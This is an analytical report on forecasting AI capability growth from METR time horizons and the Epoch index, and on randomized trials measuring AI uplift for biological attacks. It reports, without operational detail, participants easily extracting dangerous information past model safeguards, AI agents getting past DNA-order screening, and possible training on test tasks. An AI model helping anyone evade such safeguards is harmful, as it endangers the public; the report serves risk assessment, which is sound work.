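score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if each shares a test with a third, so a chain of overlapping benchmarks links the models of 2023 to those of 2026, even though a test that was hard for the earlier models may be trivial for the later ones.

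The ECI's units are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and nobody can tell from a model's score what job it can do. Nguyen and Fithian see this as the main trade-off between the two measures: the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside them, whereas the time horizon has meaningful units but covers a narrower range of tasks.

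Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points above the previous best. In September, Epoch estimated that the frontier had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The new score was above that trend, which agrees with METR's finding of rapid growth. The agreement adds some support because the methods differ, but less than two independent experiments would. The ECI also draws on many tests of coding and mathematics, and developers train their models to do well at both.

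### What the slope does to a projection

Suppose a government wants to know when public models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. If the present horizon is h, the target H and the doubling time T, the wait is

T × log₂(H / h)

Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. That would take about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, ending in late summer 2027, or 18 months at seven months per doubling, ending around May 2028. The table adds a middle case, METR's January estimate of 131 days per doubling, and a more distant target of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

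| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 9 months | 22 months |
| 4.3 months | 7 times | 11 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 18 months | 43 months |

An error in the starting level matters less than an error in the slope. If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time. An error in the slope changes the length of every doubling, so its effect is larger for more distant targets. The fastest and slowest cases differ by nine months on when the horizon reaches a working month, and by 21 months on when it reaches a working year.

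If it takes a year to pass a law and staff a regulator, models' time horizon will have grown from 27 hours to about 270 on the fast trend, or to about 90 on the slow one. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, also describes growth as speeding up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. If so, officials would have more time than the fast trend implies.

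The choice of slope can matter much more over longer periods. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the seven-month trend and project that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. On the 131-day trend, the same calculation gives over 100,000 times. Policy arguments should not rely heavily on either number. Both depend on the assumption that a model is twice as capable if it can complete tasks twice as long, and Nguyen and Fithian find that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, are more careful with a similar 129-day trend, and describe their projections of AI-built software as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

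A legislature could avoid guessing the date by writing a law whose duties begin when a tested model passes a stated level. Such a law would need a test that is reliable at that level, and METR's experience in 2026 suggests that the test may stop being reliable before models get there. Creating a regulator would also still take a year. The fast trend is therefore a better argument for creating the regulator early than for choosing now the level at which it should start refusing permission.

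### Trends in cyber and biology

Trends in cyberattack and biology are more relevant than trends in software engineering, which is not itself a means of mass harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. Models had gone from struggling with beginners' exercises to completing some tasks that normally require an expert with many years of practice. The eight-month estimate predates all 2026 models, so the current doubling time may well be shorter.

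The institute also reported rapid progress in biology and chemistry, where models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some written tests, including questions about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. These results provide less evidence about autonomous work. The tests measure the percentage of correct answers, and laboratory biology has no well-established time horizon that a forecaster could extend. Once models beat the experts, a written test can also measure little further progress.

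METR has looked at time horizons outside its own task suite and found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons differ in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some dangerous field were a hundredth of the horizon in software, and both grew at the same rate, the dangerous field would be 6.6 doublings behind, or two years on the fast trend and nearly four on the slow one. A government that knew only the shared growth rate could infer that danger was approaching, but not how close it was.

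### From longer software tasks to mass harm

Amodei concedes that most disturbed people may lack patience. Longer time horizons are particularly relevant here, because an AI agent that could carry out a month-long project by itself would supply some of the patience as well as the skill. But a forecaster who draws that conclusion from METR's trend line has to assume more than that the line will continue.

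One assumption is that success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the differences that Kwa and colleagues list between METR's tasks and real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks automatically. None involves other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or penalise a single mistake. An attack on a hospital network or an attempt to make a pathogen would often differ in all these respects. Defenders respond, materials run out, and one error may alert the police or infect the attacker. Cyber attacks are closer to METR's conditions than biological ones, since an intruder can usually tell at once whether a piece of code has worked.

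Data from inside a developer show that the length of task AI agents can manage can be much shorter in ordinary work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, against METR's figure of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the popular projections are badly inflated. METR's figure does look too high for ordinary work, but the same data still show fast growth. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded at 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. On those estimates, the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven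 months.

The forecast also assumes that a 50 per cent success rate is good enough for an attacker. It often is when the attacker can tell that an attempt has failed and loses little by trying again. But an attack that needs ten successive steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has only about one chance in a thousand of succeeding if failure at any step ends it. GPT-5's results suggest that retrying also has limits, since repeated attempts do not help a model that always fails at a particular task.

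Using time horizons to forecast danger also assumes that mental work is an attacker's main obstacle. A time horizon describes what a model does alone at a computer, whereas the danger depends on how much the model helps a human attacker. A model with a short horizon could be very useful to someone who needs only a few correct answers. If the remaining obstacles are laboratory skill, equipment and supplies, even a model with a horizon of a year might add little.

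Finally, for a dangerous capability to increase harm, it has to get past any classifiers to people who would misuse it, and help them more than it helps everyone else. A longer time horizon in cybersecurity also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so the same trend could reduce or increase the damage from attacks, depending on who gets the model first and how quickly they act. A licence to release would work largely by changing that balance, which the trend does not measure.

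## How well the extrapolations have held up

A government that plans around a trend line needs to know how wrong such lines have been, and in which direction. So far, extrapolations of benchmark results have mostly been too low, while claims about practical work based on those results have often been too high. A line fitted to old models may not hold for new ones, and forecasters who add their own judgement may still get the dates wrong. Readers can also misinterpret a number that was forecast accurately.

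### Old lines and new models

In March 2025 METR put the longest time horizon at about an hour and the doubling time at about seven months. Twenty months later, in November 2026, that trend implies a horizon of

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

METR reported up to 27 hours, nearly four times what the seven-month doubling trend predicted. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, so the doubling time over the period was about 4.2 months. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, 13 months later than they did.

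The seven-month trend proved too slow almost at once. A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes, which the trend would not have reached until September. Alongside the seven-month figure, METR had published a better guess, that growth had possibly sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). At that rate, the horizon would have reached 32 hours by November 2026. The seven-month figure looked safer because it drew on six years of models, while the four-month figure drew on only one.

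Some of the gap may come from the change of tasks, because METR measured the 27 hours on a newer and harder set. But horizons also grew faster than the trend when the tasks were the same. On the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold rise in nine months, whereas doubling every seven months would give a 2.4-fold rise. The older suite gives almost the same ratio. The change of tasks therefore cannot explain the faster growth in 2025, though it may have added to the gap since.

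Thomas Kwa, who worked on the original paper, defended it in a January note for METR (2026). Kwa thought the most important numbers were the long-run slope and the prediction that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030, and that the paper had done well on both. But Kwa also estimated that growth since publication had been about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. If anything like that pace continues, models will reach a one-month horizon in 2027, so Kwa's verdict now looks too generous.

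Malo and colleagues ran a similar check on a larger group of models. They fitted a line only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight exceeded the line's predictions, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. Malo and colleagues warn that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. The eight misses are also weaker evidence than they seem, since one lasting acceleration would produce all of them.

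More recent trend lines have been more accurate, though they may have been slightly too fast. Malo and colleagues' fit to models from 2023 to April 2026 reaches 40 hours around December 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also projected week-long tasks by late 2026. The reported 27 hours is about six weeks behind that schedule, well within the measurement error.

Extrapolations of the Epoch Capabilities Index have also been too low, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring above the trend in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). A line fitted to Anthropic's models up to that October would have missed about half of the next year's progress.

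METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The cause of the acceleration is disputed. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters for the next forecast because growth driven by better AI could speed up further, while growth that depends on spending would slow when spending does.

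### What forecasters expected

People who forecast with judgement as well as trend lines have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Four of its AI questions had resolved by the summer of 2025. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later reported that superforecasters had on average given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

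The forecasts were furthest off on the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent, with median dates of 2035 and 2030. Four questions are a small sample, and all four concern tests with checkable answers, the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest. The tournament is good evidence that careful people underestimated benchmark progress, but weak evidence on whether they also underestimated AI's effects on the world.

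Specialists have continued to underestimate it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and within weeks Cotra considered those for software engineering much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, against METR's finding of about two. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that some experts moved their expectations forward as a result. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.)

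Forecasts of about a year by people who followed the data closely have done better. In late 2025 about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on the time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68 per cent chance that it would pass 16 hours, which it did.

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive by the end of 2027. Assessments of its accuracy vary with what is measured. The project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month Naam compared the scenario's projected task lengths with records of AI use inside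 OpenAI and Google, and found the projections more than 100 times too long.

These grades can all be right. The research speed-up is an estimate of how fast models improve, while Naam's comparison is about how long a job an AI agent can reliably finish in ordinary work. A company could double its rate of progress with assistants that handle short jobs, if there are enough short jobs. *AI 2027* assumed that research would speed up as AI agents became able to do long, independent work, but so far it has sped up without most of that work.

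### What the hours mean

METR's curve rests on an assumption about difficulty. If a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, then the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as hard for AI as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. In their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. The simpler of their two models puts a flexible curve f in place of the straight line:

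log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

As in METR's version, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Every AI model shares the same f, which need not be a straight line but never decreases, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. The more elaborate model gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around f, and lets related tasks share part of that variation. It also accounts for how repeated attempts tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, an AI model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60 per cent of the time. In METR's data they do so 83 per cent of the time, so a sixth attempt adds much less information than a first.

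Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the task families, fitting each statistical model to the rest and scoring its predictions for the missing families. Both of their models beat the best version of METR's approach on all 12 scores they calculated, mostly through better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods almost agree on the strongest AI models. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, and a rise in horizon from 4 minutes to 15 meant a much smaller change in ability than the same multiple would suggest elsewhere on the chart.

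They do not, however, challenge the exponential growth shown in METR's chart. Their second model also gives each AI model an ability score that is not measured in hours, and once rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

That endorsement is conditional. Nguyen and Fithian list five requirements for a valid measure and test two: whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal multiples of time mean equal steps in difficulty. They assume the other three, that the tasks resemble real work, that one number can capture ability, and that the human times are sound. They also see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue past the longest available tasks, which take about 30 hours, though a projection to a working month assumes that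 it does.

### Criticisms of the tasks and the human times

Critics have disputed what Nguyen and Fithian took for granted. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's problems but called the premise flawed, because the time a person needs to solve a problem is a strange measure of how hard it is for a machine.

For software, the evidence is mostly against Marcus, because the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's tasks as a whole. It also predicts success fairly well on mathematical puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from a public puzzle site, measuring human time by the five fastest solvers of each. Success fell as human time rose, and the best models' horizon doubled about every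 75 days.

Marcus has a stronger case elsewhere. METR found only a weak link between how long questions about videos take humans and whether AI answers them correctly. OpenAI found no link between the price of freelance coding jobs and a model's success at them, though price should roughly follow the hours involved. Kwa admits to not knowing why. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

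Witkin calls the people who supplied the human times an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster, and that a different way of averaging would raise the human times by about 25 per cent. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would lengthen the estimated task times. Kwa's main defence is that the tasks span a 10,000-fold range of lengths, so errors of this size barely affect the slope.

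METR's estimate of long-run growth is more reliable than its estimate of the recent speed-up, which rests on the least certain figures for how long tasks take humans. Suppose those figures are right for the shortest tasks but gradually drift upwards until the longest are three times too long. Across a 10,000-fold range, or 13.3 doublings, the error amounts to 1.6 doublings, so a measured doubling time of seven months should be about eight. But if the whole error falls between one hour and 16 hours, a range of only four doublings, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about six. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about the acceleration in 2025.

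METR has measured some of this noise. About 80 per cent of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, so the top horizons are probably too high. One rough correction cuts them by about 30 per cent, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

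Developers might also train their models on the test tasks, deliberately or not. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, and their topics were public. When METR removed the tasks it had published in full, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of them, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm.

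None of these corrections changes the dates much. A 40 per cent cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace.

The gap between tidy tests and real work is much larger. METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. By Naam's figures, AI agents with an 80 per cent success rate managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter adjusted upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

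A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If ability at real work grew as fast as the benchmark, it would trail the benchmark by about 18 months, and the benchmark would still be a useful early warning. Naam argues that ability at real work grows much more slowly, so the lag keeps lengthening. OpenAI's records are the best evidence available, but they cover less than a year, which is too short to settle the question.

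### Whether Mythos was on trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power behind it, though many people took it for a sudden leap.

Ball gives no figures for either, so readers cannot check the claim as stated. It is also easy to misread, because a model can be exactly as capable as expected for its computing power and still arrive early if its developer increased that power faster than expected. Officials need the trend by date because they have to decide when to act.

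On that measure, Ball is roughly right if the comparison is with recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and doubling every 131 days would bring that to about 16.5 hours by April. METR estimated 17.4 hours for Mythos, though its estimates become unreliable above 16. The seven-month doubling time published in March 2025 gives less than four hours for the same date, so anyone still using it would have greatly underestimated Mythos.

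But software horizons do not measure the skill that caused the alarm, which was finding serious flaws in widely used programs. A model can gain that skill as its general ability rises steadily, and the trend line does not show when this will happen. Ball notes that experts had discussed and forecast expert-level hacking for years. Even so, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders after the announcement. If Mythos was on trend, institutions were unprepared for a model they could have foreseen, which is a stronger reason to build up oversight early than a freak result would be. Ball wants transparency rules and private inspectors to provide that oversight, and opposes both licensing and nationalisation. The trend is not evidence for any one of these options over the others.

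### How the errors affect policy

An underestimate leaves officials less time to prepare. Officials who began drafting a rule in March 2025, to take effect 20 months later, would have designed it for models with a seven-hour horizon and applied it to models with a 27-hour one. Official reviews also struggle to keep up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an early update to the International AI Safety Report because a yearly edition could not keep pace. Between January and August 2025, the horizon of the best systems had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

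Safety verdicts can go out of date too. In late 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend. METR had earlier concluded that further incremental development of such models was unlikely to create danger by automating AI research. A year later, METR reported that AI probably accounted for most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The 2025 verdict may well have been right about that model, but it was a poor basis for predicting the following year.

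A planner could use the past error as a safety margin. The real doubling time after March 2025 was about 60 per cent of the published one. If the current estimate of 3.6 months is too long by the same proportion, public models will reach a one-month software horizon around May 2027. If the doubling time returns to the old seven months, they will reach it around May 2028. A regulator that needs a year to hire staff and develop tests is already too late for the earlier date, and would have to start by May 2027 to be ready for the later one.

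The same margin does not apply to forecasts of harm. Models have improved on benchmarks faster than predicted, but their performance on practical work has lagged far behind their benchmark results. An official who moves every forecast date earlier could therefore expect a model to help someone make a pathogen much too soon. A time horizon also does not measure how much a model helps a human attacker. To measure that, researchers have to observe people attempting the work with and without a model.

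## Trials and expert estimates of AI's contribution to mass harm

Researchers measure uplift in randomized trials. They give one group an AI model and the other only the tools it already had, usually the internet, then compare the results. Most of these trials concern biology, because a single attacker with a contagious pathogen might start an epidemic. They test the step in Amodei's argument where AI gives the ability to people who have only the motive. The rest of the evidence is estimates by experts and forecasters.

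### Why the comparison group matters

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Within an hour the chatbots had named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested how to get them, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The organisers concluded that such models would make these pathogens widely accessible. But no group tried the exercise with a search engine alone, so it could not show whether the chatbots gave the students any more help than an hour of searching would have.

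Later studies added a comparison group without AI. RAND asked 45 people to plan attacks in teams, some using a model and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts scored the two sets of plans about equally. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students and found no statistically significant gain from using it. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

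Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed these studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They argued that the models added little to what people could already find online, and noted that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the pathogen, and no study had linked better information to success at these later stages.

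This was a fair reading of the limited evidence on 2023 models. However, a trial with 45 people can easily miss a sizeable effect, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had helped with three of the four studies.

The claim that models added little to what people could already find on the internet became harder to defend in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. o3 answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, against 22.1 per cent for virologists working in their own specialities. The sceptics' best remaining argument was that a novice with good advice would still fail at the laboratory work, which only a laboratory trial could test.

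### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

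Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, initially including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Those judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

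Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
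| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could have been anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect they had expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

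The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members than of the comparison group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate of 1.42 combines all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, but the researchers devised that analysis after the trial. The result for growing cells is significant only when they leave out people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions, and it could easily be luck because the trial compared several tasks.

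Records of participants' activity help explain why AI made so little difference. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

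Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions and a novice would not know to ask them. They also suggest that the participants had not learned to use the models well. If lack of practice was the main problem, uplift could grow as people gain experience with AI, even if the models do not improve.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus is also simpler to build than influenza and cannot reproduce on its own. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, ask a person for help or continue after eight weeks.

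### Computers, written plans and experts

By mid-2026, researchers had run about eleven trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks. None had tested experts in a laboratory. In another laboratory trial with novices, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a basic exercise with bacteria. It had at most ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

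*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices working on a computer instead. In Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates, most recently for its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

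| Trial | Participants | Work | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Mid-2025 models | No significant gain in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and coding tasks | Mostly 2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | One unreleased model | Material gain in radiological plans only |
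| Anthropic (2026) | PhD-level biologists | Written biological plans | Early 2026 models | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

AI has helped novices far more on computer tasks than in the laboratory. On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. These tests score only the answer, so a participant who copies a correct one counts as fully uplifted. In a laboratory, that person would still have to do the work. The sample was also small, since ten people answered all the written questions and the other 47 typically did one coding task each.

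Most worryingly, nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be put to dangerous use, despite the models' safeguards against providing it.

In the Amazon trial, biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Experts judged the model's instruction in biology to be as good as an expert's in 19 per cent of cases, but access to it did not make plans materially better than those written with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised old ones. A smaller real effect could fail that standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon used the radiological result to retrain the model and tighten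 its filters, and reports that the model then passed the same test.

Biologists with doctorates seem to gain more than novices. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, they did significantly better with AI, though none of their plans was fully workable. In a 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled experts' scores on a written virus-reconstruction task. Experts know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. They are much rarer than novices, and if AI makes them more dangerous without increasing their number, that would be a reason to monitor laboratories and their staff at least as much as the public.

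### Later models and rare attackers

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Models have since improved a great deal, and the longest software time horizon has risen from under two hours to 27 hours.

Scores on virology tests have risen less sharply. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that a new model, Beam, scored 52 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, only joint third among 13 models. All 13 beat the expert benchmark on a related test about human pathogens. But o3 had already scored twice as high as virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test when a trial found that using o3 and its rivals did not improve novices' laboratory work. Higher scores on that test are therefore weak evidence that a new trial would turn out differently.

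A change in how people use the models could matter more. The 2025 participants asked chatbots for advice, whereas GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that carry out some biological design work themselves. An agent that checks its own designs might avoid the errors that held up the novices on the DNA task. But people still do most of the physical work, for which YouTube was the most useful aid.

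Governments could find out by repeating the trial. Righetti wants one about every six months and puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, in the same range as building a major biology benchmark. Time is a greater difficulty, because four people took more than a year to prepare and run the trial. Righetti accepts that companies may release models between trials as long as they can tighten the safeguards later. Developers of open-weight models can't meet that condition because they can't recall a model after releasing it.

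More frequent trials would still miss effects that occur in very few people. Suppose a new model enabled one novice in a thousand to make a dangerous virus. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include 100,000 of them. The volunteers also differ from the attackers in Amodei's argument, who might be unusually determined and could spend years on the project. A trial can measure how much AI helps ordinary people with limited time, but not how many others would keep trying.

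### What experts expected of better models

Between December 2024 and February 2025, before the Active Site trial and the release of o3, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (The dates come from a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.) It asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

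| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The institute says that superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of the effect of better models. Both groups mostly expected that AI would not match the best virologists until 2030 or later. The institute and the research group SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025, months after the survey. The institute thinks models have probably reached another of the listed capabilities too.

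Taken literally, the experts' answers would mean that the annual risk had already risen to 1.5 per cent, but this inference is doubtful because the answers are not very consistent. AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza would be far more dangerous than AI that did well on a test of laboratory problems, yet the median risk estimate is slightly lower for influenza. The experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would have many other skills. The Active Site trial has since shown that a model can pass without making novices much more capable.

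The safeguards behind the 0.4 per cent figure have three parts:

- a requirement that frontier models be closed rather than open-weight;
- protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- laws in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen both their customers and their orders.

The estimate is for the combined effect of all three measures, and one of them, a ban on publishing frontier models, is itself a serious restriction. It therefore does not show that DNA screening alone would bring the risk back to normal, which matters for whether licensing is necessary. It also assumes that screening works. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at tasks that include getting past such screening, so the estimate could be too optimistic unless screening improves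 along with the models.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The institute could check a different set of forecasts against a result. Before Active Site released its findings, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

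| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
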